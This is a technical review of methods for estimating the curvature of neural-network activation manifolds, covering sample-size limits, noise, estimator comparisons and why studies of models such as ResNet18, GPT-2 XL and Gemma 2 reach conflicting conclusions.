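The derivatives of T measure how fast the tangent space rotates as the latent variables change, and G⁻¹ converts this into rotation per unit of distance along the manifold. On a circle of radius r with the angle as the latent variable, the derivative of T has a squared length of 2 and G is r², so the result is 1/r². If each unit of the latent variable covered twice the angle, both the squared rotation rate and G would be four times as large, and the result would stay the same.

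This connects the pullback metric to the tangent variation that Zaher and colleagues measured in Gemma 2. For two tangent spaces with projections T₁ and T₂, half the squared length of T₁ − T₂ is exactly d times their tangent variation. Unlike Zaher and colleagues, Lee and Park divide by squared distance. For closely spaced points on a smooth manifold, multiplying the average tangent variation by d²/s², where s is the distance between neighbours, gives an estimate of Lee and Park's measure. This would make layers with different spacing easier to compare, but it would not remove noise in the tangent spaces.

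For high-dimensional activations, T is too large to store and differentiate conveniently. Lee and Park instead multiply T by random vectors, and the results average to the required trace. During training they used one random sample at a time, which takes little compute but is noisy, so a measurement would need many more samples.

### How the fit determines the answer

A fitted function can be accurate and still have the wrong curvature. Adding a ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.5 to a circle of radius 1 moves no point by more than 0.01 but changes the curvature by up to about 1.6 (0.01 × (2π/0.5)²), which is more than the circle's curvature of 1. A flexible network may add such ripples by fitting noise, and a stiff one may smooth out ripples that are real.

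Lee and Park demonstrated both effects with 200 noisy points from the bowl z = x² + y². As the noise increased, an ordinary autoencoder learned surfaces with more intrinsic and extrinsic curvature. Moderate penalties on curvature during training made the learned surface more accurate. Too strong a penalty on extrinsic curvature flattened it nearly to a plane, and too strong a penalty on intrinsic curvature turned it into a cylinder.

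Reconstruction error doesn't always show which fit to trust. On noisy motion-capture data, an autoencoder that penalised intrinsic curvature and one that penalised extrinsic curvature had nearly the same average error on clean test poses (0.00237 and 0.00240). But on the action whose curvature Lee and Park examined, each had less of the kind of curvature that it penalised.

In an early study, *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2018) found that the manifolds these models learn from real images are surprisingly close to flat. Straight lines between latent variables nearly followed the shortest paths on the manifold. This flatness may come from the images themselves or from how the models were trained. Shao and colleagues tested only VAEs, on photographs of faces and house numbers. A VAE adds random noise to its latent variables during training, so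 the decoder must produce similar images throughout a small region, which discourages sharp bends. The result also concerns intrinsic curvature, so it doesn't rule out a manifold that is rolled up like a cylinder.

Even with a fixed decoder, the geometry depends on which of its outputs the metric includes. A VAE's decoder can give a variance as well as a mean for each point. *Latent Space Oddity* (2018) includes this variance in the pullback metric and reports that doing so gives much better distances and interpolations. It also finds that standard decoders estimate the variance poorly, so including it without correcting the estimates could introduce new errors.

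The choice of topology fixes the fitted surface's total Gaussian curvature, so the data can only determine how that curvature is distributed. By the Gauss–Bonnet theorem, Gaussian curvature integrated over the area of a smooth surface is 4π for any surface with the topology of a sphere and zero for any torus. If the activations lie on a flat sheet and the analyst chooses a sphere for the latent variables, the fitted surface can only approximate the sheet by flattening like an empty balloon, with strong curvature around the rim.

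An analyst can check how much these choices matter by refitting the data with different amounts of smoothing and, where plausible, a different topology. If several fits predict held-out activations equally well but differ in curvature, the activations do not determine the curvature at that scale.

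## How many points a curvature estimate needs

A sample can determine curvature only if its points are close together compared with the size of the bends, and in high dimensions even a very large sample is sparse. Statisticians have worked out how quickly the error of the best possible estimator falls as the sample grows. Several groups have tested estimators on shapes of known curvature, mostly in far fewer dimensions than network activations have.

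### The best possible error rates

Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*, consider n random points on a d-dimensional manifold with k bounded derivatives. They prove that the best error any method can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

- n^(−(k−1)/d) for tangent spaces
- n^(−(k−2)/d) for curvature

Local polynomial fits achieve both rates. The ambient dimension does not appear in either.

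The exponents follow from the spacing between points. Points spread over a d-dimensional sheet are about h = n^(−1/d) apart, so a bump of width h can fit between them. The limit on the kth derivative keeps the bump's height below about h^k. Such a bump changes the slope by about h^k/h and the second derivative by about h^k/h². No estimator can detect a bump that lies between the points, so these changes set the smallest error that any method can guarantee.

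For k = 3 and d = 10, the tangent error falls as n^(−1/5) and the curvature error as n^(−1/10). Halving the tangent error therefore takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many points, and halving the curvature error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many. The table gives the corresponding factors for other cases.

| Intrinsic dimension d | Derivatives k | Points to halve tangent error | Points to halve curvature error |
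|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | × 2 | × 4 |
| 10 | 3 | × 32 | × 1,024 |
| 10 | 4 | × 10 | × 32 |
| 20 | 3 | × 1,024 | × 1 million |
| 20 | 4 | × 102 | × 1,024 |

Exploiting a manifold's smoothness requires fitting many coefficients, so smoother manifolds are not as easy as they look. The estimator fits polynomials of degree k − 1. In ten variables, a polynomial of degree 2 has 65 coefficients for each normal direction, one of degree 3 has 285, and one of degree 11 has about 350,000. With k = 2, the exponent for curvature is zero, so no method can guarantee that the error will shrink as points are added.

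The rates hold only if the reach exceeds some fixed positive number and the density of points stays between two positive limits. If the reach can be arbitrarily small, adding points doesn't lower the guaranteed error, however smooth the manifold is, because two sheets may pass so close together that no sample is enough to tell which one a point belongs to. A ReLU network creases its inputs, and the guarantees don't cover creased surfaces because their reach is zero.

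Noise must be perpendicular to the manifold and no larger than about n^(−k/d). For a fixed amount of noise above this limit, Aamari and Levrard prove only that the curvature error can't fall faster than n^(−(k−2)/(d+k)). With k = 3 and d = 10, halving this lower bound takes 8,192 times as many points, compared with 1,024 times as many to halve the error when noise is within the limit.

### Fifty thousand points in ten or twenty dimensions

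Zaher and colleagues used 50,000 activations per layer, and the intrinsic dimension was roughly 15 to 26 in the layers they examined most closely. If d = 20 and k = 3, increasing a sample from 5,000 to 50,000 points lowers the best guaranteed curvature error by only 11%. Halving the remaining error would take about 52 billion activations per layer. These figures are for the hardest manifold that satisfies the conditions, so a particular layer may be easier. They also leave out the constants, so they show how slowly the error falls but not how large it is.

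The table shows how far from a typical point an analyst must look to find enough neighbours when 50,000 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1.

| Intrinsic dimension | Distance to 50th neighbour | Unknowns in a quadratic fit | Distance to that many neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 65 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 230 | 0.96 |

On the 20-dimensional sphere, the tangent space turns by about 50 degrees between a point and its 50th nearest neighbour. Zaher and colleagues estimated each tangent space from 50 neighbours, so if the manifolds they studied bend this much, each estimate averages over very different orientations. Real activations are less evenly spread, and repeated words probably form some much tighter neighbourhoods, which would leave the remaining points even sparser.

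None of these samples is large enough to meet the conditions of the proofs, which require the radius of a neighbourhood to be at most an eighth of the reach. It takes 256 points on an ordinary sphere, and about 9 billion on a ten-dimensional one, to have an average of one neighbour within that distance. The factor of one eighth is partly there to simplify the proofs, but even within half the ten-dimensional sphere's radius, 50,000 points give an average of only five neighbours.

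### Choosing the size of a neighbourhood

Aamari and Levrard's bound on the curvature error shows why the choice is difficult. For a neighbourhood of radius h and noise of length σ, it is proportional to the larger of

h^(k−2)  and  σ/h²

The h^(k−2) term comes from bending that the polynomial can't follow, and it grows with the neighbourhood. The σ/h² term comes from noise, and it shrinks as the neighbourhood grows. With k = 3, both constants set to 1 and σ = 0.02, the two terms are:

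| Radius h | Error from bending | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The best radius is σ^(1/3), or 0.27, where the two errors are equal. On an ordinary sphere with 50,000 points, a neighbourhood of this size contains hundreds of points. On the ten-dimensional sphere, a quadratic fit needs a radius of 0.66, where the error from bending is more than twice its value at the best radius.

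With enough noise, no radius gives an accurate estimate. The σ in the bound is the total length of the displacement, which grows with the ambient dimension. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, noise of 0.01 in each coordinate has a total length of 0.48. For a manifold whose curvature is 1, the best radius and the error are then both 0.78. The bound overstates the error here because it ignores the averaging of independent noise over many neighbours. But that averaging needs more neighbours than there are unknowns, which again means a larger neighbourhood.

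Chen, Li and Yao (2026), in *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives*, allow normally distributed noise in every coordinate. Their method estimates the density of the data throughout the ambient space and obtains the curvature from derivatives of its logarithm. The sampling error falls as

(log N / N)^(2/(D+10))

for N points in D dimensions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes about 90 times as many points when D = 3 and about 10³⁴⁸ times as many when D = 2,304. This is the rate of one method, and others may do better, but it is clearly useless for raw activations. Even unlimited data would leave an error proportional to σ², where σ is now the noise in each coordinate. In a test on a torus with 3,000 points and σ = 0.05, Chen and colleagues found that curvature estimates were less stable than tangent spaces.

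An analyst doesn't know the reach or the density in advance, so the theoretical best radius is not directly available. Divol (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Manifold Inference*, offers a way to choose a scale t from the data:

1. Take every group of sample points that fits in a ball of radius t, and fill in the flat region between them.
2. Measure how far the filled-in set gets from the nearest sample point.
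3. Repeat for larger t. The distance grows in proportion to t until the regions bridge the largest gap in the sample, then becomes almost constant.
4. Choose the smallest t at which the distance falls below a set fraction of t.

The chosen scale is slightly larger than the widest gap in the sample, and Divol proves that it gives tangent-space estimates that converge at the best possible rate. But some samples have no usable scale for the procedure to choose. For 50,000 points on an ordinary unit sphere, Divol's formula for a theoretically sufficient scale gives 0.09, but for the same number on the ten-dimensional sphere it gives 1.04, which is larger than the reach.

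Mirzaie (2025), in *How Many Points in a Point Cloud Is Sufficient for Accurate Estimation*, gives explicit sample sizes for curves in a plane and surfaces in three dimensions. The surface method takes a neighbour on each side of a point along both principal directions, then fits a circle through the point and each pair. On a unit sphere, the formula requires about 160,000 points to find such neighbours everywhere within a distance of 0.1 and an angle of 0.1 radians, with 95% confidence. This approach would be unworkable in high dimensions, because the share of directions within 0.1 radians of a given direction falls from around 3% in a plane to about one in 8 billion in ten dimensions.

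Mirzaie's formula for curves underestimates the number of points needed because it treats overlapping pairs of points as independent. For a curve of length 1 and a distance of 0.01, it gives 265 points at 95% confidence. With that many random points, roughly one in seven places on the curve would still have no neighbour within 0.01 on at least one side.

### Curvature from distances alone

Scalar curvature can be estimated without tangent spaces. Hickok and Blumberg (2023), in *An Intrinsic Approach to Scalar-Curvature Estimation for Point Clouds*, use the link between scalar curvature and the volume of small balls. In d dimensions, the ratio of a small ball's volume to that of a flat ball with the same radius r is approximately

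1 − S r² / (6(d + 2))

where S is the scalar curvature. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate distances along the manifold as Isomap does.
2. Estimate the density of points around each point.
3. Count the points within a series of radii, and use the density to convert each count into a volume.
4. Divide by the flat volumes, fit a quadratic function of r, and read S from its coefficient.

Small balls in a curved space have almost the same volume as flat balls of the same radius, which makes curvature hard to estimate from them. On a unit sphere, where S = 2, a ball of radius 0.5 is only 2% smaller than a flat disk. With 10,000 points on the sphere, the ball contains about 600, and that count varies randomly by about 4%, twice the effect of curvature. Hickok and Blumberg therefore used radii up to π/2, which covers half the sphere. The ball is then 19% smaller than a flat disk, and the random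 variation is about 1%. They also prove that the variance of the volume ratio is at most proportional to 1/(N r^d), so in ten dimensions, halving the radius can multiply the variance by 1,024.

Their tests used 10,000 points each from flat and hyperbolic disks, spheres of dimension 2, 3, 5 and 7, a torus, and a hyperboloid (a surface shaped like a cooling tower). They present the results as histograms and plots instead of average errors. The estimates were reasonably accurate on the disks and spheres but became less accurate as the dimension rose. On the torus and hyperboloid, the estimates had the right sign but were poor where the curvature was most negative, because the balls were large. The largest balls on the torus had a radius of π, enough to reach all the way around its tube of radius 1, so each estimate mixed the positive curvature of the outside with the negative curvature of the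 inside.

Noise could reverse the sign of the estimate. With noise of 0.03 per coordinate, one version of the method returned negative curvature for the ordinary sphere, whose curvature is positive. Using straight-line distances in the density step greatly improved the results. Hickok and Blumberg also report that an earlier method by Sritharan and colleagues, which fits curvature through tangent spaces, gave the wrong sign on a Klein bottle with noise of only 0.01.

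### Noisy surfaces in three dimensions

*Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data* (Zhang, Mezrag et al., 2025) introduced adaptive local PCA, which chooses a neighbourhood size separately for each point. The method measures the share of a neighbourhood's variance that lies in the estimated tangent plane. It estimates the plane at the largest radius where this share stays above a threshold, and the curvature at the radius where the share is lowest, because the bend stands out most there. Each neighbour at distance s and height z above the plane gives a curvature of 2z/s² in its direction. The method uses the averages of the highest 20% and lowest 20% of these values as the two principal curvatures.

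They compared the method with Hickok and Blumberg's method and with diffusion curvature, which is based on the probability that a random walk stays near its starting point for a fixed number of steps. Diffusion curvature has no sign, so the comparison uses only its correlation with the true Gaussian curvature. Each shape had 5,000 points. RMSE in the table is root mean square error.

| Shape | Noise | RMSE, adaptive PCA | RMSE, ball volumes | Correlation, adaptive PCA | Correlation, diffusion curvature |
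|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 0 | 0.46 | 1.30 | 0.996 | 0.445 |
| Torus | 0.1 | 1.39 | 7.49 | 0.865 | 0.270 |
| Torus | 0.5 | 2.05 | 19.94 | 0.408 | 0.243 |
| Ellipsoid | 0 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.988 | 0.149 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.1 | 0.85 | 6.73 | 0.325 | 0.057 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.5 | 2.06 | 20.85 | −0.018 | 0.048 |
| Saddle | 0 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 0.747 | 0.398 |
| Saddle | 0.1 | 0.40 | 4.03 | 0.603 | 0.333 |
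| Saddle | 0.5 | 0.78 | 13.23 | 0.363 | 0.327 |

Adaptive PCA had the lower error in every case except the noise-free ellipsoid. But a low error under noise doesn't mean that the method still detects curvature. On the ellipsoid, the correlation between its estimates and the true curvature fell to 0.325 at a noise level of 0.1 and disappeared at higher levels. On the torus, its error stayed at about 2.05 as the noise rose from 0.3 to 0.5. An estimator that returned zero everywhere would also have a constant error, so the estimates may have shrunk toward zero. The comparison is also less conclusive because the analyst must tune the other two methods for each dataset.

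Averaging the highest 20% and the lowest 20% of the curvature values introduces its own bias. On a flat plane with noise, one average is positive and the other negative, so their product is negative and the plane looks like a saddle.

### Tests in higher dimensions

*Curvature of high-dimensional data* uses spheres of dimension 3, 5, 10 and 12, which come closest to the intrinsic dimension of activations, with noise between 0.01 and 0.05. Its basic estimate of curvature is 2 sin(θ/2)/s for two points a distance s apart whose tangent spaces differ by an angle θ. On a noise-free sphere of radius r, this is exactly 1/r.

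Tilts caused by noise again look like rotation, and the resulting error grows with dimension. If two points on a unit sphere are 0.2 apart and noise tilts each normal vector by about 0.05 radians in every tangent direction, the typical curvature estimate on an ordinary two-dimensional sphere is 1.12 instead of 1. On a 12-dimensional sphere, the tilts in the 12 tangent directions add up to more than the true angle, and the estimate is about 1.6. Averaging over more pairs of this kind would reduce the spread of the estimate but not this bias.

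The paper corrects the bias by calculating how the estimates would be distributed for each possible true curvature, then choosing the curvature that best explains the observed estimates. The correction works well on the spheres, but it requires the typical error of the tangent spaces, which comes from simulations where the noise and density are known. For a language model, both are unknown. The exact formula also applies only to manifolds with one normal direction, whereas a 20-dimensional manifold in Gemma 2 2B has 2,284.

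*Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (Levada, 2026) speeds up a score based on the covariance of each point's nearest neighbours. This score doesn't measure curvature in the usual sense, so the method doesn't settle how many points a curvature estimate needs in many dimensions. On 40 public datasets with up to 279 features, the average running time fell from 165 seconds to 1.35, and the median rank correlation with the slower version was 0.985. This shows that the fast formula reproduces the slow one, but the comparison includes no shapes of known curvature.

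Levada's curvature score is half the neighbourhood's total variance plus a term that can't be negative, so a perfectly flat neighbourhood has a positive score. Doubling every activation quadruples the score, although it should halve the mean curvature. The score also depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. For points on a straight line in a plane, the score equals their variance if the line runs along (1, 1) and half their variance if it runs along (1, −1).

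The table compares the tests on known shapes with the activations that Zaher and colleagues measured. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* describes one of the tests, in which the bias of Sritharan and colleagues' method grew with both the noise and the ambient dimension.

| Test or data | Intrinsic dimension | Ambient dimension | Noise per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive local PCA | 2 | 3 | 0 to 0.5 |
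| Ball volumes, spheres without noise | 2 to 7 | 3 to 8 | 0 |
| Ball volumes, sphere with noise | 2 | 3 | 0.001 to 0.03 |
| Sritharan and colleagues, sphere | 2 | 3 to 100 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Tangent angles corrected for bias | 3 to 12 | 4 to 13 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 activations | About 15 to 26 | 2,304 or 3,584 | Unknown |

None of these tests combines a high intrinsic dimension with a large number of normal directions. The 150 synthetic manifolds of Zaher and colleagues would come closer, but the researchers report no curvature estimates for them. The high-dimensional tests also use spheres, which bend equally everywhere and in every direction, so they can't show whether an estimator would find a bend confined to a few directions or a small region. Hickok and Blumberg drew their points evenly, as did Zhang, Mezrag and colleagues, so their tests don't show how uneven sampling affects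 the estimates.

A more relevant test would place a 20-dimensional manifold of known, varying curvature in 2,304 dimensions, sample 50,000 points unevenly from it, and add noise with a covariance like that of real activations. A flat manifold with the same sampling and noise would be the control.

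## Why the methods disagree about the same activations

The methods disagree partly because several of them measure different properties, so they give different results even for shapes that are known exactly. More data and less noise would therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

### A sphere and a flat torus

Take an ordinary sphere of radius r, and a torus made of two circles of radius r in separate planes:

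(r cos a, r sin a, r cos b, r sin b)

This torus needs four dimensions. A network could produce such a torus by storing two independent cyclic variables, such as the weekday and the month, in separate pairs of directions.

The sphere and the torus both have intrinsic dimension two and reach r, and their tangent planes rotate equally fast. For two points on the sphere a short distance s apart, the principal angles between the tangent planes are s/r and 0. On the torus, a step of length s that covers s₁ around one circle and s₂ around the other gives angles of s₁/r and s₂/r. Since s₁² + s₂² = s², the tangent variation is about s²/(2r²) on both surfaces, in every direction.

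The sphere and the torus have different Gaussian curvatures. The sphere always bends towards its centre, so its two principal curvatures share a normal direction and multiply to 1/r². The torus bends towards the centre of one circle when a changes and towards the centre of the other when b changes. These two directions are perpendicular, so their dot product in Gauss's formula is zero.

The table compares the surfaces in four dimensions, with the sphere's fourth coordinate always zero. The rows for MAPC and the residual assume that neighbours are spread evenly over a small round patch of radius R.

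| Measure | Sphere | Flat torus |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent variation at distance s | s²/2r² | s²/2r² |
| Gaussian curvature | 1/r² | 0 |
| Linear dimension minus intrinsic dimension | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| MAPC | 0.5/r | 0.71/r |
| Local PCA residual | R²/6r² | R²/8r² |
| Turning per unit length on the straightest path | 1/r | 0.71/r to 1/r |

The dimension gap is larger for the torus because its variance splits equally over four axes, instead of three for the sphere. On the torus, the turning angle also depends on the direction of travel. With steps of 0.1r, a path around one of the circles turns by 5.7 degrees per step, while a path that goes around both at equal speed turns by 4.1 degrees. On the sphere, every straightest path turns by 5.7 degrees per step.

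The difference in MAPC comes entirely from the choice of normal axes. The torus would also score 0.5/r if each circle's bend had its own axis. But the torus's heights along those two axes are never negative, so they vary most along the diagonal between the axes, and the singular value decomposition returns that diagonal as a normal axis.

A small change to the calculation can reverse a ranking. The residuals in the table are based on variance around the central point, the measure Zaher and colleagues use. Measuring variance around the neighbourhood's mean instead, as standard PCA does, gives R²/24r² for the sphere and R²/16r² for the torus, so the torus looks more curved. All these values are correct, and an analyst could use them to rank either surface first or to declare a tie.

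### Curvature and dimension in ResNet18

Kaufman and Azencot compared two of these measures directly on a trained network. In each layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, they calculated MAPC and the relative dimension gap,

|PC-ID − ID| / ID

They also scaled the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the largest drop between successive eigenvalues. This drop is large when a few directions account for most of the variance.

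Neither the relative gap nor the largest eigenvalue drop followed mean absolute principal curvature (MAPC) across the layers. The relative gap was high in the first two layers, although MAPC was very low in the first and much higher in the second. Towards the last three layers, the relative gap and MAPC had a weak inverse relation. The largest eigenvalue drop was similar in the first and last layers, although their MAPC differed by about four orders of magnitude. Kaufman and Azencot conclude that dimension estimates do not necessarily reveal curvature.

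The sphere and torus show that the conclusion is right, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The mismatch at the input is almost inevitable because the dimension gap there is computed from real photographs, whereas MAPC is computed from near-copies of one photograph, which form a flat box by construction. The inverse relation near the output could come from the output having only ten coordinates. PC-ID therefore cannot exceed 10, so with an ID of 5 the relative gap cannot exceed 1. Having few coordinates also raises MAPC.

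MAPC is also sensitive to small, tight bends that hardly affect PC-ID. Across 1,000 images, some principal curvatures in the late layers reached about 100. A curvature of 100 corresponds to a bend with a radius of 0.01, which can add a lot to the average curvature but almost nothing to the total variance.

Kaufman and Azencot also repeated the MAPC calculation for a ResNet50 with three ID estimators. The ID estimates varied considerably, but the MAPC profile stayed stable. This is useful evidence that MAPC does not depend much on an accurate ID, but it does little to show whether manifolds with a larger dimension gap bend more.

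Their theoretical argument that dimension and curvature need not be related uses minimal surfaces, which have equal and opposite principal curvatures at every point. However, only the mean curvature cancels on a minimal surface, so MAPC is positive unless the surface is flat. A curved minimal surface also can't fit in a plane, so it needs at least three dimensions, just as a sphere does.

A minimal surface can still supply a counterexample, for a different reason. The helicoid is a spiral ramp with coordinates

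(u cos v, u sin v, v)

When u runs from −1 to 1 and v through two full turns, the ramp's principal curvatures have sizes between 0.5 and 1 everywhere. But about 97% of the variance lies along the axis because the ramp is long and narrow. At a 90% variance threshold, its linear dimension is therefore 1, below its intrinsic dimension of 2. The dimension gap fails to detect the curvature here because of the ramp's elongated shape, and the cancelling curvatures play no part.

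Kaufman and Azencot nevertheless say that their results confirm Ansuini and colleagues' conjecture that the last layers are highly curved. The two studies agree only loosely. A MAPC of 3.0 at the output corresponds to a radius of curvature of about one third, which is a tight bend only if the activations spread over much larger distances.

### Flat neighbourhoods and crooked sentences in GPT-2 XL

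Two studies of GPT-2 XL seem to contradict each other. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mohamed Mabrok describes the model's manifold as locally almost flat. Hosseini and Fedorenko found that the path through a sentence turns by more than 100 degrees per token in every layer.

Mabrok took about 1,800 activations per layer from Wikipedia text and found a local PCA residual of around 0.00001 in every layer. The paper doesn't give the number of neighbours or the number of components kept, and the residual depends heavily on both.

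The model's intrinsic dimension peaks at about 20. If PCA kept 20 components, the residual with 20 neighbours would be zero whatever the shape of the data, as explained earlier. With the same 20 components, the earlier formula for a normal cloud gives high-dimensional noise with no structure a residual of 0.10 with 25 neighbours and 0.30 with 50. A tiny residual would therefore be guaranteed with 20 neighbours but informative with 50.

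If there were more neighbours than components, a residual of 0.00001 would be remarkable. With 20 of 1,600 directions kept, the activations would have to spread about 2,800 times further along each kept direction than along each discarded one. The neighbourhoods would probably also be large, because among 1,800 points that fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the 30 nearest to the centre extend to 81% of the radius. Nearly the whole layer would then have to be flat, which is hard to reconcile with the linear dimensions of around 1,000 that Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues found in other language models. It seems more likely that PCA kept about as many components as there were neighbours, or that a few directions with enormous variance dominated the calculation. Tight clusters, which appear in the paper's maps of the final layer, could also keep the neighbourhoods small.

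PCA can also miss strong curvature. With 1,800 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, the 30 nearest neighbours of a point are nearly 60 degrees away on average. At that distance, the bend contributes more variance than any single tangent direction, so PCA keeps it as one of the 20 components. The residual is only about 0.002, even though the neighbourhood covers a large part of the sphere.

Mabrok also measured how much the tangent space rotates between neighbouring points and reported that the values remained bounded. But any finite set of distinct points gives finite values, so this does not test smoothness.

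A different definition of curvature can make the same flat data look extremely curved. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) defines local curvature as the share of a neighbourhood's variance outside its first principal component. An evenly filled flat sheet of d dimensions therefore scores 1 − 1/d, which is 0.5 for a plane and 0.95 for a 20-dimensional sheet. The 20-dimensional sheet would score zero if the measure used 20 components instead of one.

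Large turning angles are unsurprising even if GPT-2 XL's manifold is locally flat. If all the activations lay on a flat sheet, or even on a straight line, and a text's path passed through them in random order, the path would still turn by 120 degrees on average. The turning angle is 180 degrees minus the angle at the middle of three successive points, and the three angles of a triangle average 60 degrees in any number of dimensions.

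The two findings are compatible because successive tokens in a sentence need not be close together in activation space. One could check this by comparing the typical distance between successive tokens with the radius of the PCA neighbourhoods in the same layer. If the distance between tokens is much larger than the radius, the turning angle and the residual differ in scale as well as in the object they measure.

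### Paths, patches and surfaces

GPT-2 XL illustrates the most basic cause of disagreement, which is that the methods often measure different objects. A path on a surface can bend in two ways. Its normal curvature comes from the surface's own bending, and its geodesic curvature comes from turning left or right within the surface. The two combine as

(path curvature)² = (normal curvature)² + (geodesic curvature)²

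On a sphere of radius r, the equator has a curvature of 1/r, while the circle of latitude at 60 degrees has half the radius and a curvature of 2/r. Shifting a path from that circle to the equator therefore halves the path's curvature without changing the sphere.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* blurs this distinction. Besides the grid walks, the study covered 600 sequences from LAMBADA, a collection of passages whose last word depends on distant context. In Gemma 2 27B, the paths became straighter until layers 15 to 25 and then less straight, and the effect was weaker for random text. The paper suggests that the model untangles the input manifold into a flatter geometry, but the measurement supports only the claim about paths.

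Path measures can be useful without describing a surface. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that people need more effort to process words that push the activation off its recent course. It also finds almost no persistence of direction between successive steps in the layer used for prediction. If persistence here means the cosine between steps, a typical turn is about 90 degrees, so a path can carry information about reading even when it is far from straight.

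In Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that local intrinsic dimension was highest at the last word of a sentence, where the path was also straightest. These findings are compatible because local dimension counts the directions in which nearby activations vary, while straightness compares two steps of a single text. Full stops from many sentences could lie close together and vary in many directions, while each sentence's path passes through its own full stop without a sharp turn. Treating both quantities as measures of complexity would give opposite answers.

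### Extrinsic or intrinsic

*Curvature of high-dimensional data* points out that no single measure of curvature exists above one dimension. Extrinsic and intrinsic measures differ most clearly on the flat torus, which has as much tangent rotation as a sphere but no intrinsic curvature.

Kaufman and Azencot justify their use of principal curvatures partly by saying that these fully determine the Riemann tensor. That holds only if one also knows which normal direction each value belongs to and, for manifolds of more than two dimensions, how the directions of bending line up. In four-dimensional space, a sphere and a torus can both have the list 1/r, 1/r, 0, 0. The average of the list is then the same for both, although their Gaussian curvatures are 1/r² and 0.

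In an appendix, they compare MAPC with three other averages, based on the mean curvature, the Riemann tensor and the sectional curvatures. All four behave similarly across the layers of their networks, but they are computed from the same neighbourhoods, fitted Hessians and unit of length, so any trend produced by the near-copies or a change of scale would appear in all of them. The averages based on the Riemann tensor and sectional curvatures were consistently larger, possibly because those curvatures add up products over all normal directions, while MAPC divides by the number of normal directions.

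Methods can also disagree because some ignore the sign of the curvature. Brandon and colleagues conclude that noise-robust representations have low curvature, because noise during training lowered the Gaussian curvature near the class centres from positive to negative. They mean low in signed value. The absolute value would fall to zero and then rise again, so networks trained with the most noise may have more strongly curved representations than those trained with an intermediate amount. Someone using an unsigned measure could report that noise first flattens the representation and then bends it.

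### Units and normalisation

A small sphere has the same shape as a large one but higher principal curvatures, so its MAPC is higher. Estimates of intrinsic dimension, however, can be almost unaffected by the radius. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tests eight estimators on five-dimensional spheres in ten-dimensional space and reports that their estimates barely changed with curvature. The survey's explanation is that a fixed number of neighbours covers the same proportion of the sphere whatever its radius.

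Two studies of the same layer could disagree about whether it became more curved during training just because the activations shrank and only one study used a measure that depends on their scale.

Rescaling individual coordinates also changes the manifold's shape. Suppose a torus has one circle of radius 10 and one of radius 1, so its principal curvatures are 0.1 and 1. Rescaling every coordinate to equal variance, as He and colleagues did before measuring their paths, gives both circles the same radius and therefore the same curvature. Curvatures measured before and after such rescaling are therefore not comparable.

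### The metric

Mabrok's study of GPT-2 XL uses the Fisher–Rao metric on the manifold in its theory, but measures curvature with a PCA residual based on ordinary distance. Even a reliable residual near zero would therefore not determine the curvature under the Fisher–Rao metric.

Very short lengths under this metric do not imply zero curvature. Mabrok notes that the metric becomes degenerate where the model is almost certain of the next token, and describes the manifold there as metrically flat. In the earlier example with three tokens, however, the activations form a plane whose Gaussian curvature under the Fisher–Rao metric is ¼ everywhere, including where one token has a probability of 99.9%.

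As a remedy, the paper suggests adding a small multiple of the ordinary metric. In the three-token example, this would lower the curvature from ¼ towards zero where the model is most certain, because the added part dominates there. The analyst's choice of multiple would then determine how much of the plane counts as curved.

### Scale

A manifold can be smooth at one scale and strongly curved at another. Kaufman and Azencot cite work by Poole and colleagues on random networks, in which a circular path of inputs became more curved with depth. In Kaufman and Azencot's own untrained VGG networks, MAPC rose in the early layers and then fell to nearly zero. These results don't have to conflict, because Poole and colleagues studied a large circle, while Kaufman and Azencot measured tiny patches around single images. A network can fold a large circle many times and still leave most tiny patches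 almost flat. Scale is only one possible explanation, since the networks and the curvature measures may also differ in other ways.

A set of points may not resemble a manifold at some scales. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) examines token embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before its first layer. It tests whether the dimension around a token changes in ways that are impossible on any manifold with a given reach. It also tests a looser model, called a fibre bundle, separately at small and large radii. The embeddings fail the manifold test, so a curvature calculated from their neighbours would describe a smooth surface that the evidence suggests does not exist.

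Mabrok accepts this result for the embeddings but argues that later layers do form a manifold, because two estimators of intrinsic dimension agree from layer 1 onwards. Both estimators use distances to nearest neighbours, so their agreement is weak evidence. Running the embedding paper's test on later layers would be more direct. Mabrok also suggests estimating the dimension at several neighbourhood sizes, which would be worth doing before any curvature measurement, since a large change in the estimate would mean that the data do not lie on one well-defined manifold.

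### Estimation error

Two methods that target the same quantity can disagree because at least one is biased. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* stresses that an estimator can converge to the true curvature with unlimited data and still be far off for any realistic sample. In high dimensions, the chance that a simple estimate falls close to the true value can be almost zero.

In the earlier example of two points on a unit sphere with noisy tangent spaces, normally distributed tilts give about a 24% chance of estimating the curvature to within 10% of its true value on a two-dimensional sphere. The chance falls to about 5% on a 12-dimensional sphere and practically zero on a 30-dimensional one.

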